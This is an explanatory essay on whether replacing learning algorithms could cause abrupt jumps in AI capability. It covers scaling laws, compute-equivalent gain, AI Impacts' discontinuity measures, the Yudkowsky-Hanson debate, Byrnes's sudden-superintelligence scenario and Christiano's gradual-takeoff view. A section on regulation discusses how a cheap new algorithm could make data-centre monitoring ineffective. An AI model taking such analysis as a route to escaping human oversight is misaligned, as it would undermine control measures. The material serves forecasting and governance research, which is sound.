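# Abrupt Replacement of Learning Algorithms and Gradual Growth of Trained Models in Machine Learning

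## Learning algorithms, trained models and how a jump is measured

A learning algorithm is the procedure that turns data and computation into a trained model. The trained model is a fixed set of numbers used for tasks such as translating a sentence or answering a question. Developers can improve an AI system by running the same procedure for longer or at a larger scale, or by replacing it with a better one. Scaling up has brought fairly predictable improvement. Researchers disagree about whether replacing the procedure could bring sudden improvement, and the answer affects how much warning people would have before a far more capable system appears.

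Machine translation in 2017 shows both kinds of change. The standard network for language was the LSTM (long short-term memory), which reads a sentence one word at a time and carries a running summary from each word to the next. Because each step depends on the one before it, the hardware can do little of the work in parallel. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) replaced this design with the Transformer, in which the positions in a sentence draw directly on one another through an operation called attention. The team trained a base version for 12 hours on eight graphics processors and a larger version for three and a half days. On BLEU, a score of how closely a machine's output overlaps with human translations, the base version reached 27.3 from English to German. The larger version, with seven times the computation, reached 28.4, a gain of 1.1 points. GNMT,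 an LSTM-based system from Google, had used about as much computation as the larger Transformer and scored 24.6, so the change of procedure raised the score by 3.8 points at roughly equal computation.

### Loss, compute and scaling laws

Language models in general are usually measured by their *loss*, since BLEU applies only to translation. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, averaged over a body of text. A lower loss is better. A loss of 2, in natural logarithms, means the model typically gave the right token a probability of about 13.5 percent.

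A network's *parameters* are the numbers inside it that training adjusts step by step. *Training compute* is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that training takes. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) estimates about six operations per parameter for each token of training text. Two are for running the model forward on the token, and four are for the backward pass, which calculates how to change each parameter. Compute C is therefore about 6ND for N parameters and D tokens. OpenAI's GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, so its training compute was roughly 3 × 10²³ operations.

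A *scaling law* is a fitted curve that gives loss as a function of these quantities. Kaplan and colleagues trained Transformers with up to 1.5 billion parameters and found that loss fell as a power of compute, with an exponent of about 0.05, when they chose the model size well. Ten times the compute cuts the loss by only 11 percent or so. The textbook *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) locates the importance of the result elsewhere: the power laws hold over many orders of magnitude, so developers can predict an expensive model from cheap ones. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, fitted a fuller version:

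L = E + a/N^α + b/D^β

E is the loss that even an ideal predictor would have, because text is never fully predictable. The term with N is the loss added by the model's finite size, and the term with D is the loss added by the finite amount of training. The constants a, b, α and β come from experiments with one learning algorithm. Increasing N or D lowers the loss along the curve for that algorithm, but a new learning algorithm can have a different curve.

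### What belongs to the learning algorithm

The learning algorithm includes the architecture (the layout of the network), the training objective, the optimizer (the rule for updating the parameters) and the rules for scaling up. A better ratio of training text to parameters is therefore a better learning algorithm, even if the architecture stays the same. Kaplan and colleagues had advised developers with ten times more compute to make the model 5.5 times larger and use only 1.8 times more text. Hoffmann and colleagues trained over 400 models and concluded that model size and text should grow in equal proportion. To test this rule, they trained Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, using the same compute as Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens. Chinchilla did better across a wide range of tasks. The formula above, with the constants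 that the team fitted, gives a loss of about 1.99 for Gopher and 1.94 for Chinchilla. In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) calculated that the new rule cuts the compute needed for a given loss by a factor of two to four at the scale of the largest models of the time.

Careful selection of training text is harder to classify, because it lets the same learning procedure reach the same performance with less compute. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists data as a separate input, alongside compute and algorithms. An essay published by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, describes better data as part of "software progress" and probably the source of most of it. Ho and colleagues concede that their statistical method cannot distinguish better data from better use of data. It is sensible to keep data selection separate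 from the learning algorithm, and to use "software progress" only for measurements that mix the two.

Reasoning training is reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, which teaches a language model to work through long chains of thought. It counts as a change of learning algorithm because it gives the model a new training objective, but it fits the usual measurements badly. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) leave it out of their measurements in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* and note that its benefits come with a much higher cost each time someone runs the model. Tools around the model, such as a search engine or a program that calls the model repeatedly, improve the system without altering the parameters or the procedure that produced them, so they count as a change to neither the trained model nor the learning algorithm.

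### Three curves that share the name of progress

People who argue about whether AI progress is smooth often have different curves in mind. One is the loss of a single model during training. Kaplan and colleagues found that this curve also follows a power law after a short initial stretch, and that they could roughly predict its later part from its earlier part. A second curve, which a scaling law describes, joins the final results of many separate models trained with one method at growing scale. A third tracks the best systems in existence at each date, as developers change the method, the data and the compute all at once. A smooth training run is weak evidence about whether progress from one method to the next is smooth, because each new learning algorithm starts its own training run.

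Progress across a series of models over time can itself be measured in two ways. *Frontier progress* is the improvement of the best systems, while *catch-up progress* is the fall in the compute needed to match what an earlier model could do. The two can differ widely. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) attributes advances at the frontier mainly to training compute, which grew nearly 5,000-fold over the period studied, compared with a 7.5-fold gain from algorithmic improvements that developers shared. Over the same period, the compute needed for modest levels of capability fell by factors of up to 8,000. That last figure measures catch-up progress, and applying it to the frontier would greatly overstate the contribution of new algorithms there.

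### Compute-equivalent gain

To compare learning algorithms, researchers convert a difference in performance into a difference in compute. If algorithm B with compute C/f performs as well as algorithm A with compute C, then the *compute-equivalent gain* of B over A is f. An innovation that halves the compute needed for a given loss has a gain of 2. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) credits the concept to Davidson and colleagues. In the translation example, the base Transformer beat GNMT from English to German with a seventh of the compute, so its gain on that test was at least 7. From English to French, the base Transformer did worse than GNMT, and only the larger Transformer beat it, with about a sixth of GNMT's compute. The size of a gain therefore depends on the task and on the level of performance at which the algorithms are compared.

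It can also depend on scale. Suppose that the reducible part of the loss (the part above E) is pC^(−α) for the old algorithm and qC^(−β) for the new one. Setting the old loss at compute C equal to the new loss at compute C/f, and solving for f, gives

f(C) = (p/q)^(1/β) × C^(1 − α/β)

When the exponents are equal, C drops out and the gain is the same at every scale. When the new algorithm has the larger exponent, the gain grows with compute. For instance, with exponents of 0.05 and 0.06, a million times more compute multiplies the gain by ten, even though neither algorithm has changed. This is a *scale-dependent improvement*, and Gundlach and colleagues report that the move from the LSTM to the Transformer was one.

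They conclude from this that a rate of algorithmic progress means little unless the baseline algorithm is stated. For example, in a series of ever larger Transformers that all use the same method, the gain grows by about 63 percent a year when measured against the LSTM but does not grow at all when measured against a plain Transformer. In the limiting case, the old algorithm levels off at some performance regardless of how much compute it gets. The gain past that point has no finite value, so the standard unit cannot express such an advance, even though it would be a candidate for the most dramatic kind of jump.

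Researchers can measure the gain directly with side-by-side training runs. For long historical periods, they more often estimate it as a residual, the improvement that growth in compute doesn't explain. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) compares this to how economists estimate productivity growth, and warns that the simplest version, which multiplies compute by a single factor for algorithms, is wrong where gains depend on scale.

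### Jumps in years of past progress

A large gain need not be abrupt, since large gains may be normal in a field. AI Impacts, a research group that has studied sudden advances in technology, therefore measures a *discontinuity* as the number of years the earlier trend would have needed to produce the same improvement, minus the years that actually passed. In an example from its *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, a quantity stood at 600 units five years ago and had been growing by two units a year, and a new development takes it to 800. The extra 200 units equal 100 years of progress at the earlier rate, and subtracting the five years that passed leaves a discontinuity of 95 years. Because of that subtraction, a field that makes no progress for a century and then makes all the expected progress at once shows no discontinuity. AI Impacts counts a jump of ten years as substantial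 and one of a hundred years as large. Its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) lists ten events that were clearly above the hundred-year threshold.

For exponential trends, calculating the size of a jump requires logarithms. If efficiency normally triples each year and a new algorithm suddenly improves it tenfold, the jump equals t years of normal progress, where 3^t = 10. Solving for t gives ln 10 / ln 3, or about 2.1 years. If the previous advance came six months earlier, subtracting that time leaves a discontinuity of about 1.6 years.

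The result is sensitive to the assumed trend, which is uncertain. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a roughly two- to sixfold yearly improvement in algorithmic efficiency. Epoch AI's essay gives a best guess of tenfold for software progress as a whole, with an 80 percent interval from 2 to 50.

| Normal improvement per year | Value of a sudden tenfold gain | Sudden gain worth ten years |
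|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 3.3 years | about 1,000 times |
| 3 times | 2.1 years | about 59,000 times |
| 6 times | 1.3 years | about 60 million times |
| 10 times | 1.0 year | 10 billion times |

Training efficiency has been improving about threefold a year, so an algorithm could cut the compute needed for training by 99 percent and still fall well short of AI Impacts' threshold of ten years of progress at once. That threshold suits ships and bridges better than AI, where a jump of two or three years could matter a great deal. The number of years a jump represents also depends on the trend it is compared with. Training compute for the largest models has been growing about fivefold a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Combined with the threefold gain in efficiency, that makes about fifteenfold growth a year at the frontier, and against that trend a tenfold jump is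 worth only about ten months.

The shape of the trend can matter even more than its speed. In *Discontinuous progress in history*, Grace (2020) examined the *Great Eastern*, a nineteenth-century steamship that seems to have weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. Measured against linear or exponential growth in ship size, it was around 400 years early. But the record of naval ships, which Grace used as a stand-in, looks more like a curve that accelerates towards infinity, and against that curve the ship was only 11 to 13 years early.

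### Abrupt in idea, in performance or in effect

"Abrupt" can describe the arrival of an idea, a jump in measured performance, or a sudden effect on the world. Grace's cases show that one of these can happen without another. In 1986 physicists found a ceramic that conducts electricity without resistance at around 30 kelvin. The material surprised theorists, but its temperature was not far above the existing trend. The big jump came a year later, from a related compound that worked above 90 kelvin. In transatlantic flight, years of incremental work produced a sudden jump in the record for the fastest crossing. Aircraft had been gaining speed and range since 1903, but they could not compete for that record until they could fly some 1,600 miles without a stop. When Alcock and Brown managed it in 1919, they averaged about four times the speed of the fastest liner.

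A jump in performance may also have very little effect. The *Great Eastern* apparently never filled its cargo holds and ran at a loss for years. The first transatlantic telegraph cable, in 1858, cut the time for a short message from over a week to less than a day, but failed after about a month.

A new learning algorithm might appear in a single paper, show a modest advantage at the scale its inventors can afford, and reach the public only after other teams have spent years building on it. It might also spread within months once models trained with it pass some threshold of usefulness, even if their loss had been falling smoothly. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress* distinguishes a discontinuous rise in AI capability from one that is continuous but very fast.

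There are three views about how learning algorithms will improve. The first is that a far better algorithm could arrive suddenly, because intelligence may rest on a simple method that nobody has found yet. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* sets out this argument and judges it weak. The second is that algorithms will improve in many small steps, each new one only slightly better than the one it replaces. The third is that a few large changes bring most of the gain, but the gain appears gradually as developers apply more computing power. Gundlach and colleagues supply the main evidence for this third view.

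## The case for an abrupt replacement

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, argued in a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson that AI could improve very suddenly. Learning calculus lets a person solve thousands of problems that would otherwise each need separate work, and he thought an insight into how thinking works might do the same for an AI. He also expected that an AI would eventually rewrite its own algorithms, with each version better at producing the next. Hanson replied that ability comes mostly from many small improvements.

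A simple equation shows why self-rewriting could be abrupt. Suppose a system's ability I grows at the rate cI^p, where p measures how strongly present ability speeds up further improvement. The system starts at 1 and at first grows by 10 percent a year. After twenty years its ability is 4 if p is 0.5, and 7.4 if p is 1. If p is 1.5, its ability grows without limit as the twentieth year ends, unless some physical limit stops it first. In these terms, Yudkowsky claimed that only a narrow range of values of p would give progress at a pace people could follow.

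Steven Byrnes, a physicist who now works on AI safety at the Astera Institute, revived the scenario in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), but his version doesn't depend on AI rewriting itself. ("Foom" is slang for a sudden leap in AI ability.) He expects a small group with little hardware to find a new kind of learning algorithm, probably in 5 to 25 years. Systems built with it would go from seeming irrelevant to being *superintelligent* within two years, meaning they would work things out much better and faster than people in essentially every field.

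### The cortex and the genome

Byrnes's main evidence is the human cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain, which has about 100 million repeating units, each with roughly six layers of cells. He regards the cortex as more or less a single learning algorithm that starts from random settings and, with help from a few other brain structures, learns vision, language, movement and reasoning. Neuroscientists have proposed dozens of conflicting theories of how it works. He argues that someone could turn a correct and complete theory into a program that did everything the cortex does, but existing simulations are far more limited. He concludes that at least one very powerful learning algorithm remains undiscovered.

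Readers of the essay disputed the inference from the brain to an unknown algorithm. One suspected that machine learning has already found much of what the cortex does, in a form that neuroscientists would not recognise. Another, who had built models of the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain, thought that the cortex and the Transformer do roughly the same job and that language models lack an equivalent of the deeper structures. In that case, the next advance would be an addition to language models, which would be a much less abrupt change. However, people learn from far less data than language models do, so some better way of learning exists, though it is less certain that it is a wholly separate algorithm.

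Byrnes thinks the algorithm is fairly simple because the genome is small. Human DNA has about three billion letters, or some 750 megabytes at two bits each, and that has to describe the whole body. Little evolution separates people from chimpanzees, yet people went on to invent farming, science and rockets with no change to the human brain's design. A person can also learn to operate an unfamiliar robot by remote control with a few hours of practice. Byrnes expects that one AI design could likewise teach itself robotics or industrial design, without a separate research project for each.

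The size of the genome limits how long the recipe can be, but it is much weaker evidence of how many discoveries the recipe contains. One reader of *Foom & Doom 1* commented that the genome has plenty of room for twenty separate innovations, each hard to find. In another comment, Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, observed that a 30-page guide could explain the core of modern language models, even though they took many years of research to develop.

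### Why nobody has found it yet

If such an algorithm existed, someone would probably have found it by now, given how much money it could make. Byrnes concedes that technologies with extreme profit potential seldom arrive suddenly, years after they became possible. He lists as exceptions wheels on suitcases, Bitcoin, the "torpedo" baseball bat of 2025 and, arguably, the nuclear chain reaction.

The suitcase and baseball bat examples show only that a simple idea can go unnoticed in a neglected field, since few people were trying to improve either product and the gains were modest. Bitcoin fits Byrnes's argument better, because its 2008 design combined cryptographic tools that had existed for years. But it was worth almost nothing for more than a year after its launch, so even this sudden idea took effect gradually. Physicists discovered nuclear fission in December 1938 and had a reactor running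 four years later, so there was little delay once they understood the physics. Byrnes accepts this and replies that some missing piece of understanding may be holding up AI in the same way. That is possible, but an advance that depends on new basic science is different from one that everybody overlooked.

Hard theorems support Byrnes's argument better. The Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the prime numbers, is still unproved despite a million-dollar prize. Many proofs that look elegant took enormous work to find. Byrnes also mentions causal inference, where confusion lasted for decades until Judea Pearl and others supplied a simple framework. So a simple answer can stay undiscovered even when many able people want it. But the comparison fails in one respect. Unlike an incomplete proof, which proves nothing, an incomplete learning algorithm may still learn something useful, and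 people could notice it and build on it.

### Search without small steps

Another argument for abrupt change is that gradual improvement can't produce some new technologies. A neural network's parameters can be moved from any setting to any other in small steps, and training looks for a series of steps that keeps lowering the loss. Evolution makes small changes to DNA in a similar way, provided that every organism along the path can survive. But no series of small, useful changes turns a carriage into an aeroplane, or TNT into a nuclear bomb. Engineers had to combine ideas from elsewhere. If learning algorithms are like these technologies, years of refinement may never turn a language model into its best successor, which could come from a line of research that most people ignore.

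The move from simple fully connected networks to the Transformer, the usual example of an abrupt replacement within machine learning, took several steps. The LSTM came in between, as did skip connections, which carry signals past some of a network's layers. Attention had been important in machine translation for three years before the Transformer.

A new design also does not necessarily cause a sudden jump in performance. New technologies often start out worse than the old ones, and people switch when the new one becomes slightly better. Cars were a new kind of transport, but in 1910 they were only a little better than horses for getting around. The argument from search therefore supports the sudden arrival of an idea, but performance would jump suddenly only if the new design were also nearly useless until it was almost complete.

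The history of the brain is evidence against that condition. Evolution built the brain through small changes, most of which must have been useful when they appeared, so partial versions of its algorithm would probably be useful too. One reader replied that researchers who copy the brain need not follow evolution's order. Engineers developed the steam engine from cruder machines that worked, but someone who copies a modern one piece by piece may have nothing that works until the last piece is in place.

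Byrnes instead argues that partial versions might work but could not do anything that language models don't already do, so they would attract little attention or money. This helps explain how the public could be surprised. It also means that some of the apparent jump would come from the high standard set by language models, and the new algorithm might have been improving steadily for years.

### What language models may lack

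Byrnes believes that language models get most of their power from imitation. A model that often sees certain words in a certain context becomes more likely to produce them in that context, whereas a person who hears a puzzling remark is more likely to ask what it means. Deaf children in Nicaragua who had not been exposed to a grammatical language created one, now called Nicaraguan Sign Language, but Byrnes doubts that a language model would invent grammar if its training data contained none. He compares the algorithm he expects to AlphaZero, which learned chess and Go by playing against itself and went far beyond human play.

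Reasoning training complicates this picture, because the model learns by trial and error. In *LLMs are still mostly powered by imitative learning, not RL* (2026), Byrnes replies that each attempt yields very little information. He estimates that even if reasoning training took half of all training compute, it might supply only 0.01 percent of the information that the model absorbs. A reader objected that some information matters far more than the rest. A few hundred lines of code can specify a whole learning procedure, while much of what a model learns from text is facts such as which pastry a particular bakery is known for. Byrnes broadly agreed, and he accepts that reasoning training contributes a great deal to what models can do. His estimate is therefore evidence about where a model's knowledge comes from, but very weak evidence about the limits of its ability.

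Whether those limits are real matters for Byrnes's case, because without them language models might reach superintelligence before any rival is ready. In *Foom & Doom 1*, he says he believes they never will, but he doesn't argue for it there. Greenblatt thought that if AI matches human ability before 2035, there is about a 65 percent chance that scaled-up language models will be the main reason. He put the chance that they would lead to superintelligence at roughly 30 percent. Language models might also discover the replacement themselves, though Byrnes expects them to be no more than helpful research tools, like search engines. He adds that who makes the discovery matters little to him, because his concern is the world after the change.

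By early 2026, coding agents (language models that write and run software with little supervision) had improved a great deal. Byrnes conceded in an interview that he would probably have underestimated their progress if forced to guess beforehand. He said that they could handle almost all the software people want from day to day. He also withdrew his earlier prediction that language models would "plateau". He said they could keep improving while still lacking some human abilities, just as chess programs keep getting better at chess.

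He still maintained that language models cannot keep building new concepts on top of other new concepts for years, as mathematicians have done. What a model works out on the job stays in its context window, the limited text it can consult at one time, and does not enter its parameters. He imagined millions of people and millions of language models, with each group cut off from outside information for thousands of years. The people would invent science, as people did, but he thinks the models would not. As a smaller test, he suggested giving a coding agent an unusual programming language that he had spent a year inventing and had never published. He guessed that the agent would use it less well than he could.

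A reader of *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn*, an essay defending the same claim, pointed to recent progress in getting models to keep learning. The reader cited a method, published by Sakana AI in February 2026, that quickly updates a model from a document. Byrnes thinks storing new knowledge is only part of the problem. A model that trained on its own conclusions would also absorb its own mistakes, and he thinks these would build up until it became less capable.

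In the comments on his 2026 essay about imitation, he wrote that language models lack a human way of figuring things out, "not now and not ever", but that he found it tricky to derive concrete predictions from this. This makes the claim difficult to test. When a model solves a new problem, a skeptic can always say that the problem resembled something in its training data. The growing success of language models has made his confidence harder to justify, though it has not refuted him.

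### Training on a gaming computer

Byrnes argues that a replacement, even if it is another kind of machine learning, need not depend on huge data centres as the present kind does. The scaling curves that Kaplan and colleagues published for LSTMs and Transformers already differ, and he expects the next algorithm to differ far more. He guesses that a single consumer gaming graphics card could train a system of human-level ability from scratch, with a thousandth of the compute that developers were using for language models in 2022. His point of comparison is GPT-4, which took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, so his guess comes to about 2 × 10²².

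The two parts of this guess, a thousandfold reduction in compute and "many months" on a single card, do not quite fit together. *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023), an earlier post by Byrnes, gives the speed of one high-end gaming card as 8.3 × 10¹³ operations a second. At that rate, the reduced run of 2 × 10²² operations would take more than seven years. Finishing in ten months would require a reduction in compute of about ten thousandfold. In practice, Byrnes expects researchers to use something like ten H100s, which are data-centre chips. At about 10¹⁵ operations a second each, those could finish the 2 × 10²² operations in a little over three weeks.

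He bases his numbers on the brain. In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* he gave a 75 percent chance that one gaming graphics card could run, not train, a human-level system. He treated 10¹⁴ operations a second as a generous upper bound for what the brain does. Twenty years at that rate comes to about 6 × 10²² operations, roughly a three-hundredth of GPT-4's training compute, so his guess about training is at least roughly comparable to a human childhood. One reader objected that few of the brain's connections are active at any moment, while graphics cards reach their top speed only on dense blocks of arithmetic. If so, a brain-like program could need much more hardware than an estimate based on raw operation counts.

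The 2023 estimate also assumes that people have already spent a few years making the algorithm more efficient, which supports Greenblatt's objection. He expects the first working version to be inefficient and to run on a very large cluster. He thinks that someone with far more hardware would train a system able to automate large parts of AI research, and that this would happen more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming card.

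Even a thousandfold saving in compute is a compute-equivalent gain of only about six years of progress at the recent rate of threefold per year. But Byrnes thinks that no amount of compute would bring language models to human-level ability, so the case for a very large jump depends more on that supposed limit than on the thousandfold figure.

### A sudden rise without self-improvement

The philosopher Nick Bostrom described the speed of AI progress in 2014 with a simple ratio:

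rate of improvement = optimization power / recalcitrance

*Optimization power* is the effort put into improving a system, and *recalcitrance* is how hard the system is to improve. In *AI 2027*, a widely discussed scenario of rapid progress, recalcitrance is high and rising, but research effort grows even faster because AI systems add to it. Byrnes expects recalcitrance to collapse once someone has the right algorithm. If it fell by a factor of 100 and effort stayed the same, progress would be 100 times faster, even without any AI improving itself.

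Developers could then enlarge the system, speed it up and run a million cooperating copies. Byrnes thinks getting from the first impressive results to superintelligence would take between 0 and 30 person-years of research. Self-improvement might reduce that further, but he considers it a side issue. He thinks an AI that could do excellent AI research would already be similarly good at everything else, so the decisive change would have happened before it began to improve itself.

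He finds some support in the history of language models. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, from February 2026, he estimates that changes to the core learning algorithm since the Transformer have improved training efficiency by perhaps tenfold in total. He takes this as a sign that researchers quickly get close to the best efficiency a given approach allows. He argues that a brain-like algorithm should be even quicker to refine, because experiments would be cheap and not depend on huge collections of text. He does not consider this history strong evidence, and he presents the estimate as a non-expert's impression.

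The most serious difficulty for Byrnes's timetable is that developers could add hardware or run more copies before the system reaches human-level ability. This could make up for a weak algorithm and spread the rise in ability over a longer period. Byrnes answers that something would still have to hold the system back for years after it had become impressive, and he can't see what that would be. Greenblatt suggests that the algorithm's inefficiency would hold it back. The first version might need a thousand times more computation than a human lifetime of learning, and closing that gap would take time. Developers could also combine the new method with imitation of human text to get useful systems sooner. Byrnes doubts that this would help, because a habit of repeating what others say would interfere with understanding it.

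Greenblatt put the chance of the extreme scenario at about 3 percent. In his version, a team with less computing power than 32 H100s goes from an unimpressive system to superintelligence in under two weeks, before any larger group has built powerful AI. He gave about a 10 percent chance that, before AI can fully automate AI research, there will be a jump worth at least two years of overall AI progress, and he thought people in AI safety somewhat underrate this possibility. Someone can therefore reject the essay's "brain in a box in a basement" scenario and still take a large jump seriously.

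### What would follow for regulation

Many proposals for governing AI rely on the size of data centres. Training the leading language models takes so many chips that only a few companies can do it, and governments could in principle find their data centres and ask what they are running. If Byrnes is right about compute, tens of thousands of groups and individuals around the world could train a superintelligence once the algorithm was known, because ten data-centre chips are cheap, widely available and almost impossible to track. He thinks monitoring large data centres would help only a little.

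He thinks regulating the research itself would be no easier. He believes the new algorithm will come out of work by people who experiment with small models and publish their papers and code, and he considers government restrictions on this work too unlikely to be worth discussing. He also worries that campaigns against language models could help the researchers trying to replace them, who can present their own work as safer. Secrecy might let a leading group slow down and test its systems, but he thinks this would gain months at best.

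These conclusions depend far more on the guess about compute than on the argument about the cortex. A new algorithm could be much better than today's and still need a large cluster when it first works, as Greenblatt expects. Monitoring data centres could then catch the first dangerous system, but monitoring would become less useful as the algorithm became more efficient.

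## The case for gradual improvement

Hanson's disagreement with Yudkowsky in 2008 was partly about what makes a mind powerful. Yudkowsky looked to the design of the thinking process. In the posts collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013), Hanson argued that most of a mind's power lies in its *content*, meaning anything in a system that helps it direct its attention well. Facts such as the capital of France are only a small part of content, which also includes knowing which patterns to expect and which abstractions to try. When Yudkowsky asked whether a growing baby isn't just raw data going into the right architecture, Hanson answered that genes already encode a lot about what to look for, and that parents then point children to useful patterns and tell them a great many things outright.

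Hanson's main historical case was Douglas Engelbart, who saw by 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools, which would help them build still better ones. In 1968 Engelbart's team showed the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing to a thousand computer professionals, but the team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Hanson doubted that even a glimpse of modern software would have made much difference, because useful tools also need thousands of small insights, which build up across a large community of builders and users. Yudkowsky thought instead that the tools had not sped up Engelbart's own engineers enough to start a chain of improvements. The case fits both explanations, so it gives little reason to prefer one over the other.

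Hanson also asked how far one project could get ahead of its rivals. The lead will be larger if quality depends on a few crucial choices rather than many minor ones, and smaller if rivals can copy each other. He thought farming and industry had spread more evenly than some earlier innovations mainly because information had become harder to keep secret. New technologies tend to start in many incompatible styles and then settle on shared standards. He expected AI to do the same, and thought people who started from scratch would rarely beat groups that pooled their improvements.

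Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed about whether such pooling was possible in AI. Yudkowsky thought two AI systems would in effect store their thoughts in different languages. Later experience favours Hanson. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a review of the debate's predictions, notes that developers routinely reuse what one neural network has learned in another. They can even average the parameters of two versions of the same model and get a working result. But such averaging requires a shared architecture. The inventors of a new learning algorithm could keep everyone's training text but might have no use for the parameters of existing models.

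Hanson was less successful in predicting how machines would acquire their content. He admired Cyc, a project whose staff entered common-sense knowledge into a database by hand, and he dismissed as "pure fantasy" the idea that feeding raw data into the right mathematical architecture could produce human-level intelligence. Language models have achieved a great deal by roughly that method. But their raw data is mostly what people have written, and Hanson had said that an AI would need to inherit large parts of humanity's accumulated content. The success of language models therefore supports his belief that content matters, but weakens his case that architecture can do little to gather it.

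He later argued, in a 2016 conversation recorded by the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy (2016), that the brain seems to have many different modules, and that the more modules a system has, the less an improvement to any one of them adds. If a task passes through two modules that take equal time, making one of them ten times faster makes the whole task run 1.8 times as fast, but if it passes through a hundred such modules, the same change makes it only 0.9 percent faster. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he compares intelligence to living organisms and industry, which advance through many small improvements.

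The arithmetic assumes that each improvement affects a single module. If the same procedure trained every module, a better learning algorithm could improve them all at once. Hanson's argument is therefore stronger against a sudden leap from one better module than against a leap from replacing the whole learning algorithm.

### Slightly worse versions come first

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, also expects gradual progress. In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), he observed that it is usually easier to do something slightly worse than to do it well. If many people want the result and the worse version is almost as valuable, someone will probably build the worse version first. So before anyone has an incredibly intelligent AI, someone will have a slightly less intelligent one, which will already be changing the world. This argument doesn't depend on how many parts a mind has, but it breaks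 down if few people are trying to build the AI or if the slightly worse version is useless.

Christiano accepts that new methods replace old ones. He expects a new method to start out behind, improve faster and then overtake. Suppose an established method scores 100 and improves by 20 percent a year, while a new one scores 1 and triples every year. They are equal when

100 × 1.2^t = 3^t

which gives t = ln 100 / ln 2.5, or about five years. A year before that, the new method has reached 40 percent of the old one's score, so anyone measuring both can see what is coming. The best available score doesn't jump when the curves cross, but its growth rate does, from 20 percent a year to 200 percent.

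In a discussion of Christiano's views, one commenter saw this change of slope as a reason not to extrapolate past trends beyond the arrival of a new idea. Another doubted that new ideas usually change the slope. New ideas may often sustain an existing trend. Moore's law, the steady doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, has depended on a series of techniques that each worked for a while and then reached its limits.

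Heavy investment makes sudden gains less likely, because more people are looking for them and will already have found the large, easy ones. Christiano said that people in a small field may ignore a new method until it overtakes the old one, but in a large field they usually invest well before that. A company working in secret could still surprise everyone else, even if its own staff had seen steady progress. In 2021 Christiano thought it reasonably likely that AI would look fairly different within 20 years, but unlikely within five. The leading language models still use the Transformer, although reasoning training has changed how developers train them.

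### Sorting and the size of the problem

In a comment thread about his 2021 debate with Yudkowsky, Christiano guessed that about 10 percent of the logarithmic progress on problems people care about comes from big jumps, and 90 percent from relatively smooth improvement. On a logarithmic scale, going from 1 to 10 counts as much as going from 10 to 100. By his estimate, if an algorithm became 1,000 times faster, jumps would account for a factor of about 2 and smooth improvement for a factor of about 500.

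This was a personal judgement, and Christiano said his knowledge of the subject wasn't that deep. The figure is also an average, so it could include a few very large jumps. If all the progress on one problem in ten came from a single jump, and the other nine had equal but entirely smooth progress, jumps would still account for 10 percent of the total. AI Impacts' records of past technologies are better evidence of how often jumps happen.

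He was replying to a commenter who thought new algorithms often cause jumps in performance and gave sorting as an example. Insertion sort takes items one at a time and puts each in its place among those already sorted. For n items, the work grows roughly as n². Merge sort splits the list in half, sorts each half in the same way and combines them, so the work grows only as n log n. Merge sort's speed advantage therefore grows without limit as the list gets longer.

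For lists of a practical size, the constants matter too. Suppose insertion sort takes n² steps, while merge sort takes 10n log₂ n because it does more work per item. Merge sort is then faster by a factor of n / (10 log₂ n).

| Items | Steps for insertion sort | Steps for merge sort | Speed-up from merge sort |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 332 | 0.3 times (slower) |
| 59 | 3,481 | 3,471 | about 1 |
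| 1,000 | 1 million | about 100,000 | about 10 times |
| 1,000,000 | 1 trillion | about 199 million | about 5,000 times |

If someone invents merge sort when computers can handle only 59 items, it makes almost no difference at first. If capacity then doubles every year, lists reach about a million items after 14 years, and merge sort's advantage over insertion sort grows gradually to a factor of about 5,000. But if people are already sorting a million items with insertion sort when someone invents merge sort, they get the full 5,000-fold improvement at once. The same idea can produce a smooth rise or a sudden jump, depending on how large the problems are when someone invents it.

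People had fast sorting methods early, so insertion sort, which is slower, was never used on huge lists for decades before a faster method came along. The 1890 United States census used radix sorting, which groups items by one digit at a time, done partly by machine and partly by hand. John von Neumann wrote down a merge sort for computers in 1945, around the time that Konrad Zuse independently wrote down an insertion sort.

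The commenter conceded that performance is much more continuous than ideas, because turning an idea into performance takes money, work and further ideas. But Christiano had also said that people usually find a fairly good algorithm quickly, after which progress is slow. The commenter asked whether transformative AI might have a quick early stage of this kind once someone had the right idea. If so, and if the basic idea is still missing, as Byrnes believes, that stage is yet to come.

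### Thresholds and neglected ideas

Some methods are useless until they reach a certain standard. Christiano gave the example of an old approximation algorithm that guarantees a result at least 87 percent as good as the best possible, and a new one that guarantees 92 percent. Most users would see a small improvement, but someone who needed at least 90 percent, and had been relying on a much slower method, would get answers far faster.

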